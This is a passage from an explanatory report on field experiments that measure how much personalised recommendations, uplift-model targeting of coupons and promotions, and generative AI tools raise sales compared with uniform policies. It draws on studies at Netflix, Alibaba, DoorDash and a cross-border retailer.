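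Even the 5% may overstate what prediction adds to a good generic homepage. The popular products were chosen by an algorithm that had lost most of its inputs, and nobody had designed the page to be the best one for everyone. Customers who saw it had only a day to get used to the change, and 1,000 products made up almost 90% of what they were shown. But the search engine stayed the same for both groups, so the 5% leaves out anything that personalised search results may have added.

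Personalisation also beat a popularity list in other experiments. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* reports that customers of another large online retailer searched more and bought more when rankings were personalised than when everyone saw the same bestseller ranking. At Alibaba, by contrast, customers searched more when the recommendations got worse. Both results can be right if people use the search bar when the homepage is bad and look further down a list when it is worth reading.

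Some older tests used an even weaker control. In one described by Jannach and Jugovac, personalised offers led to about 50% more ringtone downloads than randomly chosen offers. Few shops would choose offers at random, and showing the most popular ringtones might have produced much of the same gain.

### An older algorithm as the control

Companies that already have a working recommender usually test whether a new version beats the current one. The gain can still be large if the new version personalises much more of the shop. *Personalization in E-Grocery* (Scherpinski and Lessmann, 2021) tested a long personalised ranking against a short one at an online grocer, where customers buy many items at once. The long ranking raised revenue by 7% and cut search time by 3.3 seconds per item.

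Improvements to a mature system usually have much smaller effects. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, the number of plays by 0.62%, and the number of days on which a subscriber watched something by 0.21%. The positive combined effect is unsurprising because Netflix had already tested each change separately.

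The 0.37% doesn't measure the full effect of recommendations, because both groups had a highly developed recommender and the experiment measured only two months of progress. Aridor and colleagues also give a figure of about 80% for the share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations. That figure isn't a reliable measure of the effect either because, like the page views at the clothing retailer, it includes a lot of viewing that would have happened anyway.

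Adding up many small gains can also overstate the total. Aridor and colleagues compare their 0.21% gain with the 4% gain from about ten years of better algorithms, as estimated with Netflix's demand model. If every two months brought another 0.21%, ten years would bring about 13%, roughly three times the model's estimate. Progress may have been unusually fast in early 2025, or the model's estimate may be too low. Later improvements may also replace part of what earlier ones achieved, in which case the sum of the gains from a company's successful tests will exceed the recommender's total gain.

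Two mature algorithms tend to produce similar results because they recommend many of the same things. The Netflix improvements mainly replaced some of the most popular titles with moderately popular ones, and left the obscure half of the catalogue almost unchanged. Customers can also search for what a weaker algorithm fails to show them. Yuan and colleagues point out that routine tests change the quality of recommendations too little to reveal how people respond to a large change, so they studied what happened when Alibaba turned personalisation off altogether.

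Detecting small differences also requires very large experiments. In the invented shop, an experiment with about 18,000 visitors per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6 pp gain from replacing the generic list with the personalised one. If a better algorithm then raised the purchase rate from 4.6% to 4.65%, the shop would need about 2.8 million visitors per group for the same chance of detecting the increase. For most companies, a test that finds no difference between two algorithms is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good, and no evidence of how either would compare with a bestseller list.

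### Helping people search and changing what they want

Recommendations can save people the trouble of finding something they already wanted, or lead them to want something new. The Alibaba experiment contains evidence of both. Without personal data, the homepage showed 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and customers searched for 9% more products in those categories. They also typed longer, more specific queries for products that matched their earlier interests. These customers seem to have known what they wanted, so the personalised homepage had mainly saved them effort.

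The opposite happened with furniture and groceries. Because these products appeal to almost everyone, the popularity list showed 300% more of them, and customers then searched for 20% more products in those categories. Some customers apparently started looking for things they had not come to buy. The list did not use predictions about individuals, so this is also evidence that a generic list can create demand.

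*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation website. Recommending a film made people more likely to watch it than merely showing it to them did. Recommendations also changed what people believed about films and led them to look for more information. This fits the broad definition of persuasion, but the viewer learns something useful if the film is as good as the recommendation implied.

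The Netflix results suggest that better recommendations gave people more to enjoy but didn't improve the typical choice. Subscribers with the improved system watched at least half an hour (or all) of 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the share of their plays that reached half an hour fell slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues think the extra plays may have been plays of titles that people cared less about and would otherwise have skipped.

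### Price and position

Some of the benefit of recommendations comes through lower prices, even when the shop offers no discount. Visitors who saw the clothing retailer's recommendations found cheaper options while browsing and paid less for what they bought. The effect on purchase prices was stronger in categories where prices varied more, which is consistent with recommendations helping people find bargains. The lower prices offset part of the retailer's revenue from the extra purchases.

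However, *Is It Beneficial to Recommend Differently Priced Products?* found that shoppers are reluctant to buy differently priced products, so they don't simply prefer the cheapest recommendation. In a simulation from the same study, replacing such recommendations with similarly priced ones raised total sales by 5%. That is a large gain for a rule that needs no information about the customer, although a simulation is weaker evidence than a trial of the rule. The finding is compatible with the cheaper purchases in the 2015 trial, because the difference there was only 40 cents on a product that costs around $39.

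Position also affects how people respond to price. *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a half-year experiment with more than 600,000 households that could rent films through their televisions. The researchers independently randomised each film's price and its place in a row of recommendations. Households were less sensitive to the price of films towards the left, where people who read from left to right look first. Because position was random, it carried no information about a film's quality. Households may have assumed that it did, and the effect weakened over time, perhaps because they learned otherwise.

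This experiment independently varies price and prominent placement, which is a conventional way to promote a film. It shows that a recommendation can earn a company money even if the algorithm behind it predicts nothing, so a test of personalised recommendations should give the control group's list an equally prominent place. It doesn't show whether choosing films for each household would have an effect similar to that of prominent placement.

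A company can also use the position of products against its customers' interests. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a recommender that maximised profit left customers with 8.4% less consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) than one designed to maximise that surplus. But the profit-maximising recommender was no worse for customers than several recommenders in common use.

### When the algorithm learns from the experiment

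A recommender keeps updating its predictions from what people do, so an experiment can change the system it is meant to test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos reminding viewers to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users.

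The campaign had the opposite effect. Compared with a control group, users in the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall, and their use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. These are intention-to-treat effects, which average over the whole treatment group, although only 18.5% of it received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole increase came from the additional people who received one, their overall use rose by about 13% of the average user's. The platform stopped boosting the reminders for a user as soon as she had received one, so this is a large effect for one short video.

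Luo and colleagues think the algorithm caused most of the lasting effect. Before the campaign, it had shown some users little celebrity content, so it had few chances to learn that they liked it. It learned this from their response to the reminders and kept showing them more celebrity videos after the campaign ended. The persistence of the effect and the changes in people's feeds both fit this explanation, but the researchers did not switch off the algorithm's learning for a comparison group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that learning from other causes.

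If the explanation is right, the effects of a message and of AI are hard to separate on a platform like this. Even if everyone in the campaign got the same kind of generic reminder, much of its effect may have come from the personalised videos that followed. A shop that tests a standard promotion inside a personalised feed could similarly credit the promotion with sales that came from better predictions, and a test that stopped when the promotion ended would miss the later sales.

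## Uplift models and the gain from targeting promotions

When a company uses AI only to choose who gets an ordinary coupon, the gain from AI is how much more the targeting policy earns than the best uniform policy.

### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

Suppose the invented shop can email each of its past customers a £5 coupon. A sale earns £20 without the coupon and £15 with it. Half of the customers (group A) are regulars, of whom 50% buy without a coupon and 52% with one. The other half (group B) rarely come back, and 5% of them buy without a coupon and 12% with one.

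In *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling*, Gubela, Lessmann and Jaroszewicz (2019) call a model that predicts who will buy a response model. It picks out group A, while an uplift model picks out group B, where the coupon changes more decisions. In this example, sending coupons to the likeliest buyers is the worst policy of all:

| Who gets a coupon | Purchases per 100 customers | Profit per customer |
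|---|---|---|
| No one | 27.5 | £5.50 |
| Group A only | 28.5 | £4.40 |
| Group B only | 31 | £5.90 |
| Everyone | 32 | £4.80 |

Sending coupons only to group B adds £1.10 per customer compared with sending them to everyone, and £0.40 compared with sending none. Sending none is the best policy that treats all customers the same, so the predictions add only £0.40. The other £0.70 of the £1.10 comes from ending a promotion that lost money, which the shop could have done without AI.

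The margins determine how much uplift a coupon needs to pay for itself. If a customer buys with probability $p$ without a coupon and $p+\tau$ with one, the coupon pays only if $15(p+\tau) > 20p$, or $\tau > p/3$. Group B needs an uplift of 1.7 percentage points and has 7, while Group A would need 16.7. Even if coupons raised the regulars' purchase rate by 10 points, more than the 7 for occasional customers, sending them to the regulars would still lose money. Gubela and colleagues make a similar point about customers who spend different amounts, and therefore model extra revenue instead of extra purchases.

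### Estimating uplift

No customer reveals both potential outcomes, so the shop needs an experiment that sends coupons to randomly chosen customers. Let $W_i$ be 1 if customer $i$ got a coupon and 0 if not, $Y_i$ whether she bought, $X_i$ what the shop knew about her beforehand, and $p$, from here on, the share of customers who got coupons. The aim is to estimate the uplift

$$\tau(x)=E[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\mid X_i=x].$$

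The simplest method fits two separate models. One learns to predict purchases from the customers who got coupons, the other from those who did not, and the estimated uplift is the difference between their predictions:

$$\hat\tau(x)=\hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x).$$

Any prediction software can do this, but the results are often poor. *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types* (Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi, 2017) explains that each model is fitted to predict purchases, which isn't the same as predicting the difference. In the coupon example, purchase rates without a coupon differ by 45 points between the groups, while uplift differs by only 5. Two models fitted mainly to the 45-point gap can easily miss the 5-point one. Subtracting one prediction from the other also combines their errors. If each prediction is typically off by 3 points and the errors are independent, the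 difference is typically off by about 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 5-point gap the shop is looking for.

A second method transforms the outcome so that a single model can predict uplift directly. It replaces each customer's purchase with

$$Z_i = Y_i\left(\frac{W_i}{p}-\frac{1-W_i}{1-p}\right).$$

If half of the customers got coupons, a purchase with a coupon counts as 2, a purchase without one counts as −2, and no purchase counts as 0. The average of these values is the uplift, although one customer's value doesn't measure that customer's uplift. In group B, half of the customers have a coupon and 12% of those buy, which contributes $0.5\times 0.12\times 2 = 0.12$. The other half contribute $-0.5\times 0.05\times 2=-0.05$, and the sum is the correct uplift of 7 percentage points. More generally, a customer gets a coupon with probability $p$, so dividing by $p$ makes the first term average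 $E[Y_i(1)\mid x]$, and dividing by $1-p$ likewise makes the second term average $E[Y_i(0)\mid x]$.

Gubela and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Lai and others with a version of this idea for yes-or-no outcomes, and extend it to revenue. If the shop uses profit instead of purchases, the transformed values average £0.80 in group B and −£2.20 in group A, so the model learns directly which customers to leave out.

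The drawback is noise, because values of −2, 0 and 2 scatter widely around an average of 0.07. A common remedy combines the two methods:

$$\Gamma_i=\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{W_i\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_1(X_i))}{p}-\frac{(1-W_i)(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i))}{1-p}.$$

This score starts from the two models' estimate and applies the transformation only to their errors. When the models predict purchases well, the errors are small, so the score has less noise. Randomisation keeps the score correct on average even if the models predict badly.

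The causal forest takes a different approach and searches for groups of people who respond differently. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used one to study reminders that encouraged college students to renew their applications for financial aid. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws 3,000 random samples from the experiment's data.
2. In each sample it grows a tree, splitting the students again and again by characteristics such as age or grades. It chooses splits that make the estimated effect of the reminder differ as much as possible between the resulting groups, and stops when the groups reach a minimum size.
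3. For a student with characteristics $x$, it counts how often each student in the data lands in the same group as $x$ across all the trees. These counts become weights $\alpha_i(x)$.
4. It estimates the effect on this student by comparing similar students who did and did not get reminders:

$$\hat\tau(x)=\frac{\sum_{W_i=1}\alpha_i(x)Y_i}{\sum_{W_i=1}\alpha_i(x)}-\frac{\sum_{W_i=0}\alpha_i(x)Y_i}{\sum_{W_i=0}\alpha_i(x)}.$$

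The forest never uses a student's own outcome to compute that student's weight. Otherwise, the trees would form groups in which the reminder looked effective by chance, and the forest would then count the same chance result as an effect.

### Scoring a targeting policy

A shop can't compare an uplift model's predictions with each customer's true uplift, but it can check whether the model puts customers in a useful order. The uplift curve, or Qini curve, ranks customers from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest and estimates the extra purchases from treating only the top share $q$:

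$$Q(q)=R_T(q)-R_C(q)\,\frac{N_T(q)}{N_C(q)},$$

where $R_T$ and $R_C$ are the purchases among treated and control customers in that top share, and $N_T$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of such customers. Suppose the coupon experiment had 40,000 customers, with 10,000 from each group getting a coupon and 10,000 not. A good model ranks group B first. In that half of the list, 1,200 customers bought with coupons and 500 without, so $Q(0.5)=700$. For the whole list, $Q(1)=900$. Coupons for half of the customers thus achieve 78% of the extra purchases, whereas coupons for a random half would achieve 50%. The Qini score summarises how far the curve lies above that random line.

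The curve in the example rises to the end of the list because coupons always add some purchases, but profit peaks halfway. Zhao and colleagues object that these curves don't measure the average outcome a company would get by adopting the policy. Gubela and colleagues note that a model with biased estimates can still be valuable if it ranks customers correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a shop with a fixed number of coupons, but a shop that must decide how many to send also needs to know where the gains stop covering the costs.

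Policy value answers that question, and a single experiment can estimate it for policies that nobody has tried. The inverse-propensity estimate uses only the customers who happened to get what the policy would have given them, and weights them up to stand in for everyone else:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_i=\pi(X_i)\}\,Y_i}{P(W_i)}.$$

Here $\pi(X_i)$ is the action the policy prescribes, $Y_i$ is now profit, and $P(W_i)$ is the probability with which the experiment assigned the action the customer got. To evaluate coupons for group B only, the shop counts only the regulars without coupons, who brought in 5,000 × £20, and the occasional customers with coupons, who brought in 1,200 × £15. Each customer had a one-in-two chance of getting the prescribed action, so the shop doubles the £118,000 total and divides by 40,000, which gives the £5.90 in the table. The estimate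 is right on average because each customer counts with probability $P$ and her profit is divided by $P$ when she does, so the two probabilities cancel.

Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*, recommend experiments of this kind, which randomise the coupon, over the usual test, in which some customers get the old policy and others the new one. A company can then use the results to evaluate any policy, including ones it thinks of later. They also note that two policies can't differ in their effect on customers they treat the same way. "Coupons for B only" and "no coupons" treat group A identically, so any difference in group A's purchases is noise. In the coupon example, a test of these two policies would need about 7,800 customers in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the £0.40 gain. Comparing only the group B customers in each arm would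 cut that to about 1,050.

A company has to compute whichever score it uses on customers whose data did not train the model. *Causal Machine Learning for Promotions* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using results from DoorDash, an American delivery company. A single model that took the offer as one of its inputs had a Qini score of 31.8% on its training data but only 0.5% on new data. The two-model approach scored 0.1% on new data. The best method scored 8.0% on new data. It predicted both the purchase and the offer from a customer's characteristics, then related the unexplained parts of the two to each other.

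### The length of a free trial

In the largest of these experiments, targeting accounted for only a small part of the gain. Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials*, worked with a software company that had been giving every new user a free 30-day trial. In the winter of 2015–16, the company randomly gave 337,724 new users 7, 14 or 30 days, and told them the length only after they had started. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 70% of the users, used each model to assign a trial length to every user, and computed the policy values on the other 30%.

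| Policy | Subscription rate, training data | Subscription rate, test data |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days for all | 14.68% | 14.63% |
| 7 days for all | 15.32% | 15.44% |
| Personalised, lasso | 15.85% | 15.62% |
| Personalised, boosted trees | 16.00% | 15.53% |
| Personalised, causal forest | 15.58% | 15.46% |
| Personalised, linear regression | 15.89% | 15.33% |
| Personalised, random forest | 17.42% | 14.82% |

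The best personalised policy, built with a lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors), raised subscriptions by 6.8% over the company's standard trial. Giving everyone a 7-day trial raised them by 5.6%, so personalisation produced only about 1.2% more subscriptions than the best uniform policy. More than four fifths of the improvement came from choosing the best of three trial lengths, which requires only an ordinary experiment.

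The gain is small partly because the lasso prescribed 7 days for 69% of users, who would get the same trial without personalisation. The gain is also uncertain. Judging from the group sizes, the 0.18-point advantage over giving everyone 7 days has a standard error of about 0.2 points in the test data. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues repeated the split into training and test data 20 times and found a significant advantage (p = 0.006), but the splits reuse the same users, so their results are not independent.

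Evaluating a policy on its training data can overstate its benefit. The random forest policy seemed to raise subscriptions by 18.7% on the training data, but it raised them by only 1.3% on new users, much less than giving everyone 7 days did. The random forest still predicted who would subscribe more accurately than the lasso.

The pattern the lasso found is plausible. Beginners given a longer trial used the software only a little more, then left it idle for weeks before the trial ended, which was associated with fewer subscriptions. Experienced users made better use of the extra time.

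### Coupons for mayonnaise

Targeted coupons did better in another study. *Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) used 22 months of supermarket records from 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, to study which households should get a coupon that cut the price of Hellmann's mayonnaise from $4.79 to $3.00. A coupon for everyone would have earned $6.45 per 100 customers, against $5.50 with no coupons, so targeting should be compared with the blanket coupon.

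Compared with the blanket coupon, machine-learning models ranged from a 30.7% loss to a 14.9% gain. The results depended mostly on the data. With only basic demographics such as income and family size, none of the machine-learning models beat the blanket coupon. When the researchers added each household's past purchases, all but one gained about 10% or more. The best policy, with a 16.7% gain, came from a hierarchical logit, a much older statistical model that estimates each household's tastes from its own purchases and uses the average household's tastes where that data is lacking.

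Across all the models, predictive accuracy was almost unrelated to profit, with a correlation of −0.08. Targeting coupons with the most accurate model, a random forest using basic demographics, earned less than sending no coupons.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody randomised the prices. Smith and colleagues argue that the timing of discounts was close to random, since retailers schedule them under annual agreements, and they found no sign that customer characteristics or competitors' prices predicted the discounts. The shops also advertised and displayed the mayonnaise whenever they discounted it, so the predicted response is partly a response to advertising. The analysis also counts only the profit from the current shopping trip, but mayonnaise keeps well, and a household that stocks up at $3.00 may buy less later at $4.79.

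The 16.7% is also the best result among more than two dozen combinations of model and data, measured on the same households that the researchers used to compare them. Each profit estimate has a standard error of roughly $0.25 to $0.50, so which combination ranks first is partly luck. The comparison also covers only two prices. A uniform price of $3.99, for example, might have earned more profit than either, but the shops charged other prices too rarely for the researchers to evaluate them.

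### Gifts to donors

*Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2021) offers a cleaner test, because the charity randomised its promotion. In 2014, the charity, a Catholic fundraiser in a German city, wrote to almost 20,000 church members and enclosed a small gift of three flower cards with envelopes in some of the letters. The gift added €1.16 to the cost of a letter.

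Among 2,354 people who had donated before, the gift raised the average donation by €1.22, which roughly covered its cost. The estimated effects varied widely, from a fall of €11.59 at the fifth percentile to a rise of €17.99 at the ninety-fifth. The researchers then used a shallow decision tree to search directly for the most profitable rule, without first estimating each person's uplift. The resulting rule sent the gift to a third of past donors and raised €17.61 per person after costs, 13.8% more than sending it to everyone and 14.3% more than sending it to no one. The 13.8% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. Over two years, the gain shrinks to about 8% and is only marginally significant.

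The 17,425 people who had never donated before gave an average of €0.18. For this group, the targeting policy earned €0.97 more per person than sending everyone a gift, but no more than sending no gifts. The algorithm had learned to send the gift to only 1.4% of them, so a charity could have got the same result by leaving the gift out.

### Selling as much with fewer discounts

DoorDash tested its targeting in live experiments against a uniform promotion and against no promotion. In one experiment, it offered restaurant customers a discount or free delivery to get them to try groceries and other goods. The uniform promotion raised the order rate by 2.43%, and the targeted one, which went only to customers with high predicted uplift, raised it by 2.44%. Targeting cut the cost of each extra order by 45%.

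Targeting avoided paying people who would have ordered anyway or would not have ordered in either case, but it did not bring in more orders than the blanket promotion. The savings are a large gain for a company, but targeting did not increase persuasive power in the sense of changing more people's choices.

The second experiment varied the size of restaurant discounts, and here targeting did bring in more orders. Personalised amounts raised the order rate by 2.56%, compared with 2.21% for a uniform amount, and cost 72% less. However, Xu and colleagues report no standard errors for either experiment, and the second tested only one uniform amount. If that amount was too generous, DoorDash could have made part of the saving with a smaller uniform discount.

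A similar mixture appears at a Chinese platform that sells goods from physical shops through an app. *Study* (Ciciora, 2019) reports that nine large stores on the platform switched to personalised promotions while two kept offering everyone the same one. Monthly sales at the nine rose by 1.6% relative to the other two. The researchers put the extra revenue at $270 million a year across 50 million customers, or about $0.45 per customer per month, and the saving on ordinary promotions at almost $0.25 per customer per month. Most of the extra revenue pays for the goods themselves, so the saving may well be worth more than the extra sales. With only two stores for comparison, though, a local event at either could have produced a 1.6% difference.

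### Who responds to a reminder

In the coupon example, the people least likely to buy respond most. Many companies assume the same pattern when they aim promotions at customers who seem about to leave, but the financial-aid experiment shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. In 2017, half of 25,167 students at three New York community colleges got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from about 37% to 43%.

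Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. Choosing them at random would achieve half of the full benefit. Other ways of choosing did much better or worse:

| Students reminded | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply | less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the highest uplift in a causal forest | 68% |
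| The half with the highest uplift in a simple logit model | about 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than choosing students at random. A text message can prompt a student who is close to applying, but it does little for one who may already have dropped out.

The simple logit model works because it assumes that a reminder affects students with a middling chance of applying the most. It starts with each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder, then multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone. A factor that lifts a student from 37% to 43% lifts one at 50% to 56%, but one at 5% only to 6.3%. The causal forest had to estimate this pattern from noisy data, and it exaggerated how much the effect differed between students. A predicted difference of one percentage point corresponded to a real difference of about 0.8 points.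 In simulations, the forest predicted better than the logit model only when students' responses varied much more than they seemed to in the real data.

None of these policies beats the best uniform one. The reminders cost very little and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so the colleges should remind everybody. Targeting helps when a promotion is expensive or harms some recipients. Discounts often fit that description but messages seldom do, so a company that uses AI to decide who gets a cheap message may gain little even if its predictions are excellent.

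### Why the gains shrink

All these policy values assume that the company will use its rule on people like those in the data, under the same conditions. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020) tested what happens when this assumption fails in *Targeting Prospective Customers*. They used data from a large field experiment on promotions for potential new customers to train seven targeting methods, then compared the resulting policies with uniform ones in a second field experiment.

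With ideal training data, methods that model how purchases depend on customer characteristics, such as the lasso, did better than methods that look for similar customers or sort customers into classes. This advantage disappeared when the data had any of four common defects. Simester and colleagues explain that the model-based methods use more of the information in the data, so their performance falls more when the data get worse.

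One defect is that the customers change, and the coupon example shows how much this can reduce the gain from targeting. If the share of regulars rises from 50% to 90%, coupons for group B still make sense, but the gain over no coupons falls from £0.40 to £0.08 per customer. The gain over coupons for everyone rises to £1.98, so a company using that baseline would wrongly think its targeting had improved. A real model would probably do worse, because it would also have to predict how unfamiliar kinds of customers respond.

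The same customers may also start to respond differently, perhaps because a competitor has begun a sale. Suppose the coupon now raises group B's purchase rate by one point instead of seven. That is below the 1.7 points the shop needs to break even, so the targeting policy loses £0.05 per customer compared with no coupons, and the shop could not detect this from its old data.

Coarse data can do as much harm. The shop might know only its customers' postcodes, and not which customers are regulars. Suppose occasional customers make up three quarters of the customers in half of the postcodes and one quarter in the other half. Sending coupons to the first half gains £0.80 on each occasional customer there but loses £2.20 on each regular, so the overall gain per customer drops from £0.40 to less than £0.03.

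The last defect is imbalance, such as when very few people buy. Smith and colleagues studied mayonnaise, which households did not buy on 96% of their shopping trips. They tried a standard remedy, which adds artificial purchases to the training data and removes some of the trips without a purchase. In most cases, the resulting coupons earned less.

Some targeting rules do remain effective for a while. Cagala and colleagues repeated the fundraising experiment a year later with a new group of past donors, and the first year's rule still raised substantially more than either uniform policy, though in the same campaign and city. On the Chinese platform, the effect on revenue grew at first and then declined, and it was smaller for frequent, high-spending customers. Smith and colleagues tested their policies on later purchases by the same households, which is a fair test for a supermarket with regular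 shoppers but doesn't show how well the models would work for new ones.

After a company introduces targeting, it can keep a small random group of customers on the best uniform policy and compare their results with everyone else's to measure what the targeting is still worth.

### Choosing whom to experiment on

Better targeting requires experiments, which cost money because they give some people the wrong offer. In the coupon experiment with 40,000 customers, giving coupons to 10,000 regulars cost the shop £22,000 in profit, while giving them to 10,000 occasional customers brought in an extra £8,000. The experiment left the shop £14,000 worse off than if it had sent no coupons. The resulting policy gains £0.40 per customer, so the shop would have to apply it to 35,000 customers to earn that back.

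Chen, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Policy-Aware Sampling*, propose a way to learn more from fewer people. Companies usually pick the participants in an experiment at random, which suits the goal of estimating everyone's uplift equally well. A targeting policy needs less than that. It has to get only one decision right for each customer, which is whether uplift, measured in money, exceeds the cost of the offer:

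$$\pi^*(x)=\mathbf 1\{\tau(x)>c(x)\}.$$

An error in the estimate does no harm unless it pushes a customer across that line, and the harm then depends on how far from the line she really was. Chen and colleagues call the resulting average cost the expected profit loss and recruit the customers for whom it is highest. In a simple version with normally distributed errors, a customer whose true uplift lies a distance $d$ from the cost, and whose estimate has standard error $s$, has an expected loss of

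$$d\times\Phi(-d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, so that $\Phi(-d/s)$ is the chance of a wrong decision. With a standard error of £1, a customer who is £0.10 from the line has an expected loss of about £0.05, because mistakes about her are common but cheap. At £3 from the line the loss is less than £0.01, because mistakes are very rare. It peaks at about £0.17 for customers roughly £0.75 away, and an experiment teaches the company most about whom to target if it includes many of them. Customers with erratic behaviour also rank high, since their estimates have larger errors.

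Chen and colleagues tested the method on data from a telecommunications company's campaign to win back customers and from a Starbucks promotion. Their policies earned 5% to 10% more than policies from other sampling methods, and in some cases matched them with up to 97% fewer participants. These percentages compare one way of running the experiment with another, so a company can't add them to the gain from targeting over a blanket offer. The method also relies on customers and their responses staying the same between the experiment and the campaign. A company that needs far fewer participants can repeat the experiment more often, which may be the best way to deal with such changes.

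## Field experiments with generative AI in retail and advertising

Companies use uplift models to choose who gets a promotion, but people usually still write it. Generative AI can also write the promotion, answer customers' questions and interpret their searches. A company can test any of these uses by introducing it for a random group of customers and changing nothing for the rest. The fullest evidence from such tests comes from the cross-border retailer that Fang and colleagues studied.

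### Seven experiments at one retailer

The retailer ran the experiments between September 2023 and June 2024. Its managers chose seven uses of generative AI that they considered promising, so the results don't represent a typical use. Six of the experiments randomised customers and one randomised products.

| Use of generative AI | Sample | What the control group got | Effect on sales | Effect on share who bought |
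|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | 44,614 customers | A notice that no service was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Interpreting search queries | 1.85 million customers | A basic translation of the query | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | 4.77 million customers | Human-written descriptions, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Push messages on phones | 13.7 million customers | About 2,000 human-written messages | +1.6% (not significant) | +3.0% |
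| Titles of Google ads | 1.24 million products | The sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) | −2.3% (not significant) |
| Contesting chargebacks | About 30,000 customers | Human agents | Not reported | Not reported |
| Translating live chats | About 200,000 customers | Agents who replied in English | Not reported | Not reported |

These are all relative changes. The chatbot, for example, raised the share of customers who bought something by 1.3 percentage points, from about 6.0%. For the last two uses, the only figures are the company's own estimates, which lack significance tests. It estimated that AI led to 15% more wins in disputes over chargebacks (payments that customers ask their bank to reverse) and that translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

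Where sales rose, they rose because more people bought. Fang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each buyer spent.

The retailer kept its prices fixed, so we can't tell what discount would have matched the 16.3% increase in sales. A 5% coupon might have raised sales by more or by less. The tests also used models from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are much stronger, so the same tests could give different results now.

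### What the customers would have had otherwise

The largest effect in the table comes from the experiment with the weakest control group. A customer who asks a question and learns that nobody will answer it may even get annoyed and leave, which would inflate the chatbot's effect. To check this, Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents, and with a combination in which people took over the questions it could not resolve. Dividing each reported effect by its percentage change gives the average spending in all four groups:

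| Who answered | Spending per customer |
|---|---|
| No one | $1.69 |
| Human agents | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, with human agents for unresolved questions | $2.11 |

Human agents alone achieved about three quarters of the chatbot's 16.3% gain over no service. The chatbot sold an estimated 3.7% more than the human agents, but the 95% interval runs from about −6% to +14%, so it may have sold somewhat less. The 16.3% is the relevant figure for this retailer, which kept its human agents for problems after a purchase and would otherwise have left these questions unanswered. But the 3.7% is a better guide to whether a chatbot persuades customers more than a person does.

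AI and human agents working together sold 11.5% more than human agents alone. Fang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound on what AI adds to customer service before a purchase, but that seems too generous, because the result is only marginally significant and the estimate for AI working alone is much lower.

The product descriptions show a similar pattern. The retailer placed AI-written text above any existing description, and nearly half of its own products had little or none. In the English-language part of the experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of description and by 0.03% for the rest. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the share of customers who bought rose somewhat for both kinds of product. Still, the AI seems to have helped mostly by supplying missing product information, which a copywriter with enough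 time might also have done.

The Google ads already had competent titles, which sellers had filled with popular search terms. The AI sometimes removed these terms, such as "New Arrival" from the title of a pair of sunglasses. Google's users saw the retitled ads 7.7% less often and clicked on them 10.3% less often. About three quarters of the lost clicks therefore came from fewer people seeing the ads, and the rest from a lower click rate among those who did. Fang and colleagues suspect that Google's ranking system scored the new titles lower because nobody had tuned the AI for advertising. If so, the experiment mainly shows how the titles affected Google's ranking, not how well they persuaded shoppers.

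Differences in control groups can't explain the whole spread in results, because the experiments also covered different people and tasks. Customers who ask about a product are already interested in it, while most people who get a push message are not thinking about shopping.

Weak alternatives also affect the study's estimated gain of $4.63 to $5.18 in annual sales per customer, which combines the four uses with positive estimates. More than half of this gain comes from search, which the retailer tested only in Arabic, Japanese and Polish because its existing translation had served those languages poorly. The estimate also assumes that the effects last all year and that gains from different uses can be added together. It counts revenue, not profit, and leaves out the ad titles.

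### The 40% who saw an AI-written message

The retailer introduced AI-written push messages cautiously, sending them to only about 40% of the customers in the treatment group. The other 60% got human-written messages, as the control group did. The figures in the first table are therefore intention-to-treat effects, which compare the whole treatment group with the whole control group.

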